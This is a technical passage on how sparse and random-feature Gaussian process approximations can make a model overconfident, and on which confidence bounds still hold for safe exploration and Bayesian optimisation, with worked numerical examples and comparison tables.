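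Now suppose the learner has measured each of the two inputs 1,000 times, with everything else, including the kernel error, unchanged. The correct standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.51, but the approximate model gives 0.38, a quarter less. With β = 4.9, the safety margin is 1.9 when it should be 2.5.

The inverse can amplify a small kernel error. Two nearby measurements give information about the slope of f through the difference between them. The usefulness of that difference for predicting f(1) depends on its prior variance, which is proportional to 1 − 0.980 = 0.020 under the correct kernel and 1 − 0.985 = 0.015 under the approximate one. An error of half a per cent in the kernel value therefore changes this variance by a quarter. With one measurement at each input, the inverse involves 0.020 + λ, and the noise variance λ = 0.1 is large enough that the error has little effect. With 1,000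 measurements at each, it involves 0.020 + λ/1000, and the noise term is too small to mask the error. In general, as a learner takes more measurements, smaller kernel errors can distort its posterior.

Radji and Maillard derive a bound that shows the worst case. If the kernel error is at most ε everywhere and k(x, x) ≤ 1, their proof gives

|σ̃²(x) − σ²(x)| ≤ ε (1 + 2n/λ + n²/λ² + εn/λ).

The term n²/λ² arises because the error in K is multiplied by two inverses, each as large as 1/λ, while the size of the error matrix and the squared length of the vector kₙ(x) can each grow in proportion to n. The paper removes n from the final result by assuming that λ also grows in proportion to n, λ = nλ₀. This is acceptable for rewarding a reinforcement learning agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but it would defeat the purpose of measuring in safe exploration. Under that assumption, n measurements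 of one input leave its posterior variance at λ₀/(1 + λ₀) for every n, so repeating a measurement never makes the learner more certain.

With λ fixed, the bound requires a very accurate kernel approximation. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, n²/λ² is 10⁸, so guaranteeing a variance error of at most 0.01 requires a kernel error of about 10⁻¹⁰. Reaching that accuracy would take on the order of 10²⁰ random features. Quadrature features reach it in one dimension with 14 frequencies when ℓ = 0.5, because they converge exponentially, which more than offsets the factor n². In four dimensions the same accuracy takes 16 frequencies per dimension, or 65,536 in total, and inverting the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix exactly would take less computation. Actual errors are usually far below the worst case, but the example above shows that the amplification occurs with ordinary data.

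Inducing points face a similar requirement. The bound by Burt and colleagues that holds for every possible set of observed values is

KL ≤ (t/(2λ)) (1 + ‖y‖²/(λ + t)).

Since ‖y‖² normally grows in proportion to n, this bound guarantees a good approximation only when the total residual t is small compared with 1/n. An inducing-point model has one practical advantage over Fourier features. The learner can compute the residual r(x) at any input in m² operations and add inducing points where the approximation is poor, whereas a bound on the largest kernel error does not show where that error occurs.

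The table below compares the methods, with n observations, m inducing points or features, and d input dimensions.

| Method | Cost of fitting | Cost per variance | Admissible kernels | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | n³ | n² | any | none arises |
| Subset of regressors | n·m² | m² | any | dropped |
| DTC and variational | n·m² | m² | any | added at the new input |
| FITC | n·m² | m² | any | added at the new input and, as noise, at each observation |
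| Random Fourier features | n·m², with m of order 1/ε² | m² | functions of x − x' | no correction term |
| Sparse-spectrum GP | n·m² per tuning step | m² | functions of x − x', altered by tuning | no correction term |
| Quadrature features | n·m², with m exponential in d | m² | squared-exponential, for the proven rate | no correction term |

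## How an approximate model becomes overconfident

A safety certificate compares the mean with β standard deviations. An approximation can therefore produce a false certificate by making the standard deviation too small, or by raising the mean where the data do not support it. In *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018) use the term "variance starvation" for a variance that is too small relative to the scale of the mean. Its causes range from a missing term in a formula, which one line of code can restore, to kernel parameters that the approximation has distorted.

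### A missing residual variance

Take the example with one observation, y = 2 at x = 0, noise variance λ = 0.1, threshold 0 and β = 2. The exact model certifies |x| ≤ 0.74. Now put a single inducing point at 0 and use the subset-of-regressors formulas, which drop the residual variance r(x). They give

μ̃(x) = 1.818 e^(−x²/2) and σ̃(x) = 0.302 e^(−x²/2),

so the lower bound is 1.215 e^(−x²/2). This is positive for every x, and the model certifies the whole real line after one measurement.

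Widening the interval does not fix this, because the ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same at every input, as in the earlier example with two observations. Here the ratio is 6.03, so β = 4.9 still certifies every input, and any β above 6.03 rejects every input, including the one the learner has just measured. The function f = 1.8 k(·, 0) − 0.87 k(·, 3) has norm 1.99, within the bound B = 2 used to set β = 4.9, and it would produce the observed 2 with a noise of only 0.2. The model certifies x = 3 even though the value of f there is −0.85.

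SafeOpt would not act on the false certificates in this example. It tries the certified input with the widest interval, which under this model is always 0, so it would keep measuring there forever. The false certificates become dangerous when something other than the safety model determines which input to try. If the reward is a separate function, as in the setting of Bottero and colleagues, the learner can follow the reward to any input in the certified set, which in this example contains every input.

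DTC adds r(x) = 1 − e^(−x²) back to the variance, which gives 1 − e^(−x²)/1.1. This is the exact posterior variance, and the mean is also exact, so the certified set is again |x| ≤ 0.74. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* restores the same term in its Nyström variance to counter variance starvation. The term takes no more computation than the rest of the variance, so a safe learner has no good reason to omit it.

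### When the residual variance is not enough

DTC was exact in that example because the only observed input was also the inducing point. Its variance can be written as

σ̃²(x) = k(x, x) − qₙ(x)ᵀ (Q + λI)⁻¹ qₙ(x),

where qₙ(x) and Q hold the values of the approximate kernel q in place of those of k. The prior variance k(x, x) is correct. What can go wrong is the part that the model subtracts for what the data explain. If q overstates how closely an observed input is related to x, the model subtracts too much.

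A simple example of this uses the linear kernel k(x, x') = xᵀx' in two dimensions. Functions in its space have the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the learner measures f at (1, 1) and must predict it at (1, −1), with a single inducing point at (1, 0) and λ = 0.1.

- The exact kernel value between the observed input and the test input is 1 − 1 = 0. The measurement says nothing about the test input, whose variance stays at its prior value of 2.
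- The approximate kernel depends only on the first coordinate, which is 1 for both inputs, so q = 1.
- The residual variance at the test input is 2 − 1 = 1, and the DTC variance is 1 + 1/(1 + 1/0.1) = 1.09.

The standard deviation is therefore 1.04 when it should be 1.41, and the mean is also wrong. For a measured value y, the exact mean at (1, −1) is 0, while DTC predicts y/1.1. If w = (0.5, 2.5), a noise-free measurement is 3. With β = 2, the lower bound is then 0.64 under DTC, compared with −2.83 under the exact model. Since 0.64 is above the threshold of 0, DTC certifies the test input as safe, although the true value there is −2.

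For some functions, the DTC lower bound exceeds the true value even when β is raised from 2 to the value the guarantee requires. Suppose B = 20 and w = (13, 15), which has norm 19.8. The self-normalised formula with δ = 0.05 gives β = 23.0. After a noise-free measurement of 28, the DTC lower bound at the test input is 1.4, while the true value is again −2.

The variational method has the same predictive distribution as DTC (*Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited*, 2020), so it fails in the same way. FITC does better at first, with a variance of 1.52. But it ignores the correlation between the deviations of repeated measurements, so repeating a measurement appears to average them out. After ten measurements at (1, 1), the FITC variance at the test input is 1.10, although the correct variance is still 2.

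The residual variance at the test input covers what the model cannot represent there. In both examples, the error comes from the observed inputs, where the model attributes the whole value to the inducing point although part of it comes from elsewhere. If r(xᵢ) is zero at every observed input, DTC is exact everywhere. Otherwise, q(x, xᵢ) and k(x, xᵢ) differ by at most √(r(x) r(xᵢ)), and the linear example reaches this bound. A learner can therefore detect the conditions for this failure by monitoring the residuals at its own measurements, although a large residual doesn't prove that the failure has occurred.

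*Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure of variational models at inducing points away from the data. In its one-dimensional illustration, the fitted model has almost no posterior variance near such a point, because the method treats the inducing values as virtual observations. The effect is easy to reproduce with a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1, a hundred measurements of f at 0 that average 2, and a single inducing point at 2.

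| At x = 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |
| DTC and variational | 14.0 | 0.23 | 13.6 |

The model has only one bump to fit the data, and the bump's height at x = 0 is 0.135 of its height at its centre, x = 2. To reach a value near 2 at x = 0, the bump must be about 14 high at its centre. A hundred measurements fix this height quite precisely, so the standard deviation at the centre falls.

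A well-designed implementation would place an inducing point nearer the data, and a second one at 0 would make this model exact. But Wenger and colleagues warn that inducing points far from any data become more likely as the dimension increases. Choosing inducing points from the observed inputs rules out the extreme case, but the model can still underestimate uncertainty somewhat. In the earlier comparison of four methods, for example, DTC was slightly overconfident at x = 0. Calandriello and colleagues proved that sampling by ridge leverage score keeps such errors within a constant factor.

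Wenger and colleagues develop an alternative that compresses the n observed values into a smaller number of weighted sums and then does exact inference as if the learner had observed only those sums. When the kernel parameters are fixed, discarding information cannot reduce a GP's posterior variance, so this method never underestimates the variance given all the data. The original method needed on the order of n² operations for each weighted sum. Wenger and colleagues made the number of operations linear in n by restricting which observations enter each sum, and trained models on 1.8 million data points within a few hours on one graphics processor. Errors in the variance from this type of approximation make a safe learner more cautious, whereas DTC, FITC and the variational method can either overestimate or underestimate the variance.

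### More data than features

Random Fourier features built from sine and cosine pairs have no residual to restore, and the trouble starts only as data arrive.

A model with a single frequency shows the problem in an extreme form. Its kernel is cos(x − x'), which returns to 1 at every multiple of 2π. After the measurement y = 2 at x = 0, the model predicts the same mean and standard deviation at x = 6.28 as at 0. Its lower bound there is 1.22, but the correct one is −2. With more frequencies, the waves cancel over longer stretches, but their sum never dies out for good, whereas the squared-exponential kernel does.

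Wang and colleagues show that an approximate GP can become overconfident even with a realistic number of features. They drew a function from a one-dimensional GP with a squared-exponential kernel, took observations between −10 and 0.5, and approximated the kernel with 1,000 Fourier features. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, but the variance estimates had deteriorated with 1,000. With 5,000, the predicted variance was very small compared with the mean, whereas an exact GP given the same observations still had proper intervals. The mean stayed fairly accurate near the data, but the variance estimates deteriorated in regions without observations, which a safe explorer must enter to enlarge its certified set.

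A short calculation explains the part of this that concerns the variance. Averaged over the whole real line, the products of m features with distinct frequencies vanish, and each squared feature averages 1/m. The average of the approximate variance σ̃²(x) is therefore

(λ/m) · trace of (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ = 1 − d/m,

where d is the effective dimension of the approximate model, the number of directions among its m weights that the data have determined. The exact posterior variance averages 1, because observations in a bounded region reveal nothing about distant inputs. Every direction that the data determine thus removes 1/m of the uncertainty at inputs to which the data have no relation.

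Since d can't exceed n, 100 observations and 1,000 features leave an average variance of at least 0.9. This lower bound falls to zero once n reaches m. How close the variance gets to the bound depends on the kernel and the noise. With a smooth kernel and closely spaced inputs, n observations determine far fewer than n directions, so d may approach m only after many more than m measurements.

The mean can also go wrong away from the data, for a different reason. The true function is not exactly a sum of the chosen waves, so fitting many observations closely can require large weights on waves that nearly cancel where the data are. Elsewhere nothing makes the waves cancel, just as nothing constrained the lone bump at x = 2.

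Using more Fourier features than observations does not guarantee accurate predictions either. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) shows predictions away from the data deteriorating visibly at 1,000 observations with 2,000 features. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) illustrates a considerable error with only ten observations under its chosen kernel parameters, in which the mean oscillates spuriously and the error bars grow too slowly away from the data. The same work calls the term "variance starvation" misleading because the approximation can also produce error bars that are far too wide. Fourier features can therefore make a safe explorer overcautious at one input and unsafe at another. The unsafe error matters more, but the model's output does not distinguish it from the overcautious one.

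Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the input space into parts and fitting a separate model to each, with a different type of feature, so that no model has more observations than features. Yang and colleagues keep a single model and change how it chooses its frequencies. They found that a sparse-spectrum GP with 30 tuned frequencies had too narrow an idea of where the maximum of a test function lay. To counter this, they choose the frequencies and kernel parameters that maximise

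log p(y) + α log H,

where p(y) is the density that the approximate model assigns to the data, and α sets the strength of the correction. H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the location of the maximum, so it is large when many inputs could still be the best. Estimating H takes repeated sampling from the model, and they found that expected improvement, a standard score for choosing the next input, works as a cheap substitute for that distribution.

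The correction helped in all the paper's optimisation experiments. On the two-dimensional Ackley function with 20 frequencies, the corrected model found better values than the plain sparse-spectrum GP, though the exact GP did best. On a 15-element alloy design problem with 500 initial observations and 50 frequencies, the corrected model beat the exact GP as well, because the exact GP's covariance matrix had become numerically ill-conditioned.

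These results are of little help for safe exploration. The experiments measure how close the learner came to the optimum, but not whether the intervals contained f. The correction also does little to reduce the false confidence in unpromising regions.

### Kernel parameters fitted through a sparse objective

The examples above used the correct kernel and noise variance. In practice, software usually fits both to the data, and a sparse model fits them by maximising an approximate objective. Using this objective can bias the parameters, which affects every interval, including those the approximation would otherwise have left unchanged.

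Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, found that FITC underestimates the noise, sometimes severely, while the variational method overestimates it. FITC underestimates it because two terms can account for an observation's distance from the mean: the noise variance λ, which is the same everywhere, and the residual variance r(xᵢ), which is zero at an inducing point and grows away from it. The fitting procedure can place inducing points next to observations that happen to lie close to the mean, and use r(xᵢ) to account for the others. It can then reduce λ almost to zero without fitting the data any worse, which improves the objective because a model with less noise is compatible with fewer datasets.

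In an example with 100 observations and eight inducing points, FITC estimated the noise as almost zero, although its mean missed many of the observations. The exact GP estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. Adding inducing points does not reliably help. Bauer and colleagues started FITC with an inducing point on every observation, where it agrees with the exact GP, but further optimisation moved it to a different solution with a better objective value. Many of the inducing points ended up on top of each other, which in effect removed them. On a four-dimensional problem with 1,024 observations, the first inducing points improved predictions, but adding more made them worse as the noise estimate collapsed. Predictions recovered only with many inducing points.

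The variational method overestimates the noise. Its approximate kernel matrix has rank m, so the model can explain the data along the other n − m directions only as noise. A larger λ also reduces the penalty t/(2λ) on the total residual variance. The table gives results from Bauer and colleagues for a 32-dimensional robot-arm dataset with 7,168 training points and 40 inducing points. They fitted the exact GP to 2,048 of the training points.

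| Method | Fitted noise standard deviation | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| FITC | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| Variational | 1 | 0.979 |
| Variational, started from the FITC solution | 0.213 | 0.212 |

The exact GP and FITC fits both identified the four of 32 inputs that matter. The variational method, started from a random initialisation, missed them and modelled nearly all the variation as noise. The last row shows that its objective has a better value at the good solution, but the optimiser failed to reach it. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend the variational method with careful initialisation.

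FITC's test error is almost the same as the exact GP's, so a check on prediction accuracy would not reveal that its noise estimate is 49 times too small. If the noise standard deviation in the one-observation example were too small by this factor, the model's standard deviation at the measured input would be 0.006 instead of 0.30. A true safety value of −0.1 and a noise of 0.2 would then produce a measurement of 0.1, and the model would certify this unsafe input. The exact confidence bound would still hold with too small a λ if λ were fixed in advance and the noise constant R were correct, because β contains the factor R/√λ. It may not hold if a program also takes R from the fitted noise. FITC is still used for safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses sparse models that combine FITC with a variational method, and these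 trained 30 to 40 times faster than its exact GP.

With the kernel held fixed, overestimating the noise is mostly safer than underestimating it. A larger λ increases the posterior variance at every input, and an R that is too large makes β wider than necessary, so the learner certifies fewer inputs and needs more measurements to expand the safe set. But fitting rarely changes the noise alone. Wenger and colleagues point out that overestimated noise can lead to oversmoothing, where the mean misses real variation in f. In their illustration, the variational model attributed almost all deviation from its mean to noise and had very little uncertainty about f itself near the stray inducing point. Intervals for new measurements include the noise, so they can look adequate on held-out data even when the interval for f, on which the certificate depends, is too narrow.

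A sparse model can also overestimate the lengthscale. In an example from *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016), a model with too few inducing points to follow the data reverted to a long lengthscale. This bias is unsafe because it enlarges the certified set. If the fitted lengthscale in the one-observation example is 2 when the correct one is 1, the set doubles to |x| ≤ 1.48, and at its edge the correct lower bound is −1.29. A single squared-exponential bump of lengthscale 1 also has infinite norm in the space of a kernel whose lengthscale is √2 or more, so no norm bound B makes the confidence bound apply.

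Titsias (2025), in *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, reduces the bias at its source. The original method assumes that, given the values at the inducing points, the observations carry no further information about f at the observed inputs. Titsias relaxes this with one additional parameter per observation, solves for the best values in closed form, and obtains a new penalty,

½ Σ ln(1 + r(xᵢ)/λ) in place of ½ Σ r(xᵢ)/λ.

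The new penalty is never larger than the old one, so the objective is a tighter lower bound on log p(y) for the exact model, and it takes the same amount of computation. The penalties differ most for poorly represented observations. Where the residual variance is ten times the noise variance, the penalty falls from 5 to 1.2, so inflating λ improves the objective much less.

Titsias compared the two objectives using 1,024 inducing points on three datasets with roughly 10,000 training points each, few enough to fit an exact GP as well. The scores are average log-likelihoods on test data, and higher is better.

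| Dataset | Exact GP | Original objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | 1.089 | 0.821 | 0.920 |
| Bike | 3.105 | 2.176 | 2.326 |
| Elevators | −0.386 | −0.387 | −0.387 |

The fitted noise also moved closer to the exact GP's on Pol and Bike, and the new objective closed 37 per cent of the gap in score on Pol and 16 per cent on Bike. On Elevators, 1,024 inducing points already represented the data so well that there was nothing to correct. These gains are useful for a method that requires only a small change to existing code, but they concern only fitting. A predictive variance consistent with the relaxed assumption would take n³ operations, so Titsias keeps the old prediction formula. With the kernel parameters given, the new method still returns 1.09 instead of 2 in the linear example. Less inflated noise also narrows the intervals, which makes a safe explorer less cautious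 without making its certificates more valid.

*Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2022) reports that, on synthetic data, the variational method gave reliable uncertainty estimates with any number of inducing variables, as long as the prior was appropriately tuned. A safe learner cannot assume that its prior is well tuned, because it has to fit the prior to the few measurements it was allowed to take.

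Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, replace the likelihood with a different fitting objective, a proven upper limit on the probability that a prediction misses a new observation by more than a chosen tolerance. They choose the parameters and inducing points that minimise this limit. Their sparse model uses FITC's formulas but avoids its overfitting, and its learned noise variance was 4 to 28 times that of the variational method. Its proven limits were also much lower, by a factor of more than three on a robot-arm dataset, but its test errors were somewhat larger. The proof requires training and test data drawn independently from the same distribution, whereas a safe explorer picks each input based on earlier results. The limit is also an average over that distribution, so it can be small even if the model is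 badly wrong at the few inputs just beyond the certified set.

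## Confidence bounds for inducing-point models

A safe learner that uses an inducing-point model needs a proof that the model's intervals contain the true function. Some proofs show that the approximate posterior is close enough to the exact one for the exact confidence bound to hold with a slightly larger β. Others bound the error of the approximate mean directly, or calculate how often the intervals contain the true function as data accumulate. Another approach enlarges the variance to account for the computation left out of the approximation.

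These proofs make different assumptions about how the learner chose its inputs. Data are fixed if the inputs do not depend on the noise, as when an engineer chooses all the measurement points in advance, and adaptively chosen if later inputs depend on earlier measurements. Safe exploration always produces adaptively chosen data, because the certified set depends on earlier measurements.

### Closeness to the exact posterior

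A small enough KL divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior limits the errors in the mean and the variance. If the divergence, written KL below, is at most 0.1, then Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, prove that at every input x

|μ̃(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2KL) σ(x) and |1 − σ̃²(x)/σ²(x)| ≤ √(6KL).

The result covers all inputs at once because the divergence between two distributions over functions is at least as large as the divergence between their predictions at any single input. If the exact bound holds with confidence width β, the approximate interval therefore contains f everywhere with the width

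β′ = (β + √(2KL)) / √(1 − √(6KL)).

The table evaluates this for β = 4.9, the value from the first worked example.

| KL divergence | Error in the mean, in exact standard deviations | Error in the variance | Width β′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 77% | 11.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 24% | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 8% | 5.1 |

A divergence of 0.01 thus costs the learner about a fifth of its precision, whereas at 0.1 the intervals more than double.

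The proposition does not cover larger divergences, where the approximate model can be badly wrong. Huggins, Campbell and colleagues made this objection in *Scalable Gaussian Process Inference with Finite-data Mean and Variance Guarantees* (2019), which proposes a different approximation with direct guarantees on the mean and variance. As Burt and colleagues recount it, the difference between two Gaussians' means, measured in standard deviations, can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, and so can the ratio of their variances. This matters for safety because, even when two Gaussians have the same mean and a KL divergence of only 2, the approximate standard deviation can be as small as 8 per cent of the exact one. The variational method minimises the divergence in a direction that penalises overconfidence only logarithmically.

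### Computing the divergence from the data

The learner can bound the divergence on its own data by the gap between L and Titsias's upper bound on log p(y). This holds for any inputs, observed values and inducing points, so it also holds for adaptively chosen data. The exact confidence bound covers such data too, so a learner that computes the gap in every round and finds it small has a valid interval at every input. The exact β contains ln det(I + K/λ), which is slow to compute. The learner can replace this term with ln det(I + Q/λ) + t/λ, which is never smaller and takes only n·m² operations, where Q is the approximate kernel matrix and t is the total residual variance, both at the observed inputs.

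The gap is hard to make small enough. Take n = 1,000 observations with noise variance λ = 0.1. The noise alone makes the gap roughly n·t/(2λ), so a gap of 0.01 requires a total residual t of about 0.000002, or two billionths per observation. Software usually adds a small "jitter", often around 10⁻⁶, to the diagonal of W, the kernel matrix of the inducing points, because rounding errors can otherwise make its factorisation fail. Jitter leaves a residual of up to about 10⁻⁶ even at an inducing point. Burt and colleagues prove that the upper and lower bounds remain valid with jitter, but that it widens the gap between them, typically by a few units. They call this effect very small, which is reasonable for comparing kernel parameters, but for a safety certificate, a few units is more than ten times the largest divergence that the proposition allows.

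A learner that uses standard software may therefore never be able to confirm the approximation, even when its predictions are accurate. This failure is safe because the learner can detect that it has no certificate, but confirming the approximation would require higher numerical precision or another proof.

### How many inducing points are enough

Before any data arrive, nobody can compute the gap, but a learner can estimate how many inducing points it will need. The 2019 analysis by Burt and colleagues gives an explicit number for a squared-exponential kernel in one dimension and normally distributed inputs. The eigenvalues of this kernel shrink by a constant factor b from one to the next, and b depends only on the ratio of the lengthscale to the spread of the inputs. For a failure probability δ, a prior variance of 1 and observed values with ‖y‖² ≤ n, it is enough to take

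m = (3 ln n + ln(2/(λ·KL)) + ln(1/(2λδ))) / ln(1/b),

up to a negligible correction, where KL is the divergence the learner is willing to accept.

Suppose n = 10,000, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the acceptable divergence is 0.01. If the standard deviation of the inputs is one lengthscale, b is 0.38 and the formula gives 42 inducing points. For a million observations, it gives only 56. If the standard deviation is ten lengthscales, b rises to 0.90 and the formula gives about 400 points for 10,000 observations.

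In d dimensions, m must grow like (ln n)^d, so the dimension affects m far more than the amount of data does. The eigenvalues are products of one-dimensional ones. Counting the products at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue among the 42 gives roughly 900 in two dimensions and 13,000 in three, which is more than the number of observations. The later paper by Burt and colleagues proves that if m grows more slowly than (ln n)^d, the divergence increases almost in proportion to n, whatever the observed values and wherever the inducing points lie.

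The same paper reduces the number of inducing points, m, required for the rougher Matérn kernels by choosing the points with ridge leverage scores rather than a determinantal point process. The required m falls from order n^(2d/(2ν−d)) to order n^(2d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithms. For ν = 5/2 in three dimensions, the exponent drops from 3, which was useless because it called for more inducing points than observations, to 3/4. With 10,000 observations, the new requirement is on the order of 1,000 inducing points, before constants and logarithms.

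### Guarantees that hold on average

These numbers come from averages over several sources of randomness. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, the inducing points are a random subset of those inputs, and in the most favourable version the observed values are a random draw from the model's prior.

The last assumption makes a large difference. With n = 1,000, λ = 0.1, ‖y‖² = 1,000 and a total residual of 0.000002, the average divergence over draws from the prior is at most 0.00002. The bound for every possible set of observed values is 0.1, 5,000 times larger. An average over functions gives no guarantee for the one fixed f that a safe learner faces. The explicit formula above avoids this problem because it requires only the limit on ‖y‖².

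Burt and colleagues convert the remaining average over inputs into a probability with Markov's inequality, which puts a factor of 1/δ in the bound. Reducing the failure probability δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies the permitted divergence by 50. Offsetting this takes only about four more inducing points in the one-dimensional example, but many more with a rough kernel. The assumed input distribution is the greater problem for safe exploration. The upper bounds do not require independent inputs, and the distribution may vary between measurements if its density never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed density. But the inputs have no such density when a learner picks the most uncertain candidate from a list, so only the gap computed from the learner's own data can support a certificate.

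### Bounding the error directly

An interval can be valid even when the approximate posterior is some distance from the exact one, as long as it is wide enough to cover the difference. Vakili and colleagues use this to prove a bound that never mentions the exact posterior. They start by splitting the approximate variance, with the residual variance included, into three parts:

σ̃²(x) = r(x) + e(x)² + λ‖w(x)‖².

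Here r(x) is the residual variance, which covers the projection error, and e(x) is the worst-case error in predicting a norm-1 function in the inducing-point subspace from noise-free measurements. The vector w(x) holds the weights that the approximate mean gives to the observations, so μ̃(x) = w(x)ᵀy. The last part measures how much the measurement noise affects the approximate mean through these weights.

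The prediction error f(x) − μ̃(x) then splits into four terms. Let f̂ be the projection of f onto the subspace, and let ζ be the largest eigenvalue of K − Q, the matrix of the approximate kernel's errors at the observed inputs.

- The difference between f and f̂ at x is at most B√r(x).
- The error in predicting f̂(x) from noise-free values of f̂ is at most B·e(x).
- The measurements are of f rather than f̂, and this difference changes the prediction by at most B√ζ‖w(x)‖.
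- The noise changes the prediction by w(x)ᵀε, which exceeds R‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.

Because √r(x), e(x) and √λ‖w(x)‖ are each no larger than σ̃(x), adding the four limits gives the theorem. For any single input x, f(x) is at least μ̃(x) − βσ̃(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, where

β = (2 + √(ζ/λ)) B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ)).

The upper bound holds with the same probability. The 2 in this formula can be replaced by 1. The parts of f inside and outside the subspace are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up to at most B², and r(x) + e(x)² is at most σ̃²(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first two pieces together are then at most Bσ̃(x).

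The theorem accounts for the failure in the previous section's linear example, where a learner measured f at (1, 1) and wrongly certified (1, −1). In that example ζ = 1 and λ = 0.1, so √(ζ/λ) is 3.2. With B = 20, the theorem requires β = 106 instead of the 23 from the exact formula. The lower bound falls from 1.4 to −85, which is below the true value of −2. The model still has the wrong mean and too small a standard deviation, but its inability to represent its own measurement is reflected in ζ.

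### What the interval theorem requires

Calculating ζ exactly takes a lot of computation, but ζ is never larger than the total residual t, so a learner can use t instead and still have a valid β. If t is at most λ, the first term of β is at most 3B, or 2B with the sharper argument. With 1,000 observations and λ = 0.1, this condition allows a total residual of 0.1, whereas a KL gap of 0.01 requires 0.000002. For a smooth kernel in one dimension, the weaker requirement reduces the number of inducing points by only about a dozen, because each additional point shrinks the residual by a roughly constant factor. The reduction is much larger for a rough kernel. The weaker requirement can also be met when jitter is added.

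Vakili and colleagues use Musco and Musco's sampling method, which guarantees ζ ≤ λ with high probability. The number of inducing points, m, is at most 384 times the effective dimension times a logarithm, so m is of order (ln n)^(d+2) for the squared-exponential kernel. Because the constant is large, an effective dimension of 10 and a failure probability of 1 per cent give a limit of about 31,000 points. In practice it makes more sense to place the points by any convenient rule and check t afterwards.

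The theorem covers one input at a time. For a finite list of candidates, the learner divides δ by the length of the list, and also by the number of rounds if the guarantee must hold in all of them. With B = 2, noise of the assumed variance, δ = 0.05, ζ = λ and 10,000 candidates, one round of lower bounds needs β = 10.9, or 8.9 with the sharper argument. The exact GP would need 6.9 under the same assumptions. For a continuous set of candidates, the uniform version of the theorem adds 2/√n to the standard deviation. At n = 100 and β = 10, this widens the safety margin by 2 at every input. With a prior standard deviation of 1, that would prevent most certificates, so a fine grid is usually better.

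### Why the theorem fails for adaptively chosen inputs

The noise step of the proof assumes that w(x) is a fixed vector and ε is random. But w(x) depends on all the observed inputs, and a safe learner chooses later inputs based on earlier noisy observations. The sum w(x)ᵀε is therefore not a fixed combination of independent errors, so the limit on its size does not follow.

When a learner uses earlier results to decide what to measure next, its confidence intervals can be wrong much more often than their stated rate. Suppose f(x) = 0 and a learner measures x in ten equal batches, computing an ordinary 95 per cent interval from all its measurements after each batch. Each interval misses the true value in 5 per cent of runs. But if the learner stops as soon as an interval excludes zero, it ends with a wrong interval in about 19 per cent of runs. With no limit on the number of batches, it would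 eventually do so in almost every run. SafeOpt makes similar choices. If noise raises a measurement, the certified set grows and the learner moves on, whereas if noise lowers it, the learner is more likely to measure nearby again. The errors that remain therefore tend to make inputs look safer than they are.

The exact self-normalised bound allows inputs to be chosen using earlier observations because it includes a determinant term that grows with the data. The interval theorem has no such term, and Vakili and colleagues state that it does not apply to existing sparse algorithms that choose inputs using observed values. The theorem also does not apply when inducing points are placed by maximising L, because L depends on y. Greedy variance selection and leverage-score sampling use only the inputs, so the theorem still applies to them when the inputs are fixed.

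They get around the restriction with a batch algorithm that chooses inputs by approximate variance alone and discards earlier batches when it computes new intervals. A safe learner could do the same by freezing its certified set, using a batch to measure the most uncertain inputs in it, and then updating the set from that batch alone. Given the earlier batches, the new batch's inputs do not depend on its noise, so the theorem applies. However, old data no longer narrow the intervals. Calandriello and colleagues instead prove a bound directly for adaptively chosen data, as described below.

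### How far apart the two standard deviations can be

Only the noise step needs fixed data. The approximate and exact variances depend on the inputs but not on the observed values, so a comparison between them holds however the learner chose its inputs. Vakili and colleagues state in the appendix that the approximate variance is at least the exact variance and at most 1 + ζ/λ times as large.

Neither inequality holds in general. The earlier example with observations at 0 and 1 and an inducing point at 0 contradicts both. At x = 0, the approximate standard deviation is 0.26 and the exact one is 0.29. At x = 1, the approximate variance is 7.6 times the exact one, slightly above the limit of 7.3.

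A somewhat weaker statement is true. If a > 0 satisfies ζ/λ ≤ a²/(1 + a), the two variances differ by at most a factor of 1 + a in either direction. Each observation's feature vector is the sum of a part inside the inducing-point subspace and a part outside it. The square of a sum is at most (1 + a) times the square of one part plus (1 + 1/a) times the square of the other, and ζ limits the total size of the outside parts. For ζ = λ, the factor is 2.62, so the approximate standard deviation is between 0.62 and 1.62 times the exact one.

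The interval theorem does not use the faulty lemma. The proofs of the convergence and regret rates do, but they require only that the variances agree to within a constant factor, so the rates still hold with larger constants. The correction matters more for a safe learner, because the model's standard deviation can be 38 per cent too low even when ζ is below λ.

### How often credible intervals contain the truth

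Most people plot the 95 per cent credible interval μ̃(x) ± 1.96σ̃(x), which is much narrower than any of these bounds. Under the model, it contains f(x) with probability 0.95. This probability can differ from the interval's frequentist coverage, which is the share of repeated experiments, each with new noise, in which the interval contains the value of one fixed true function at x.

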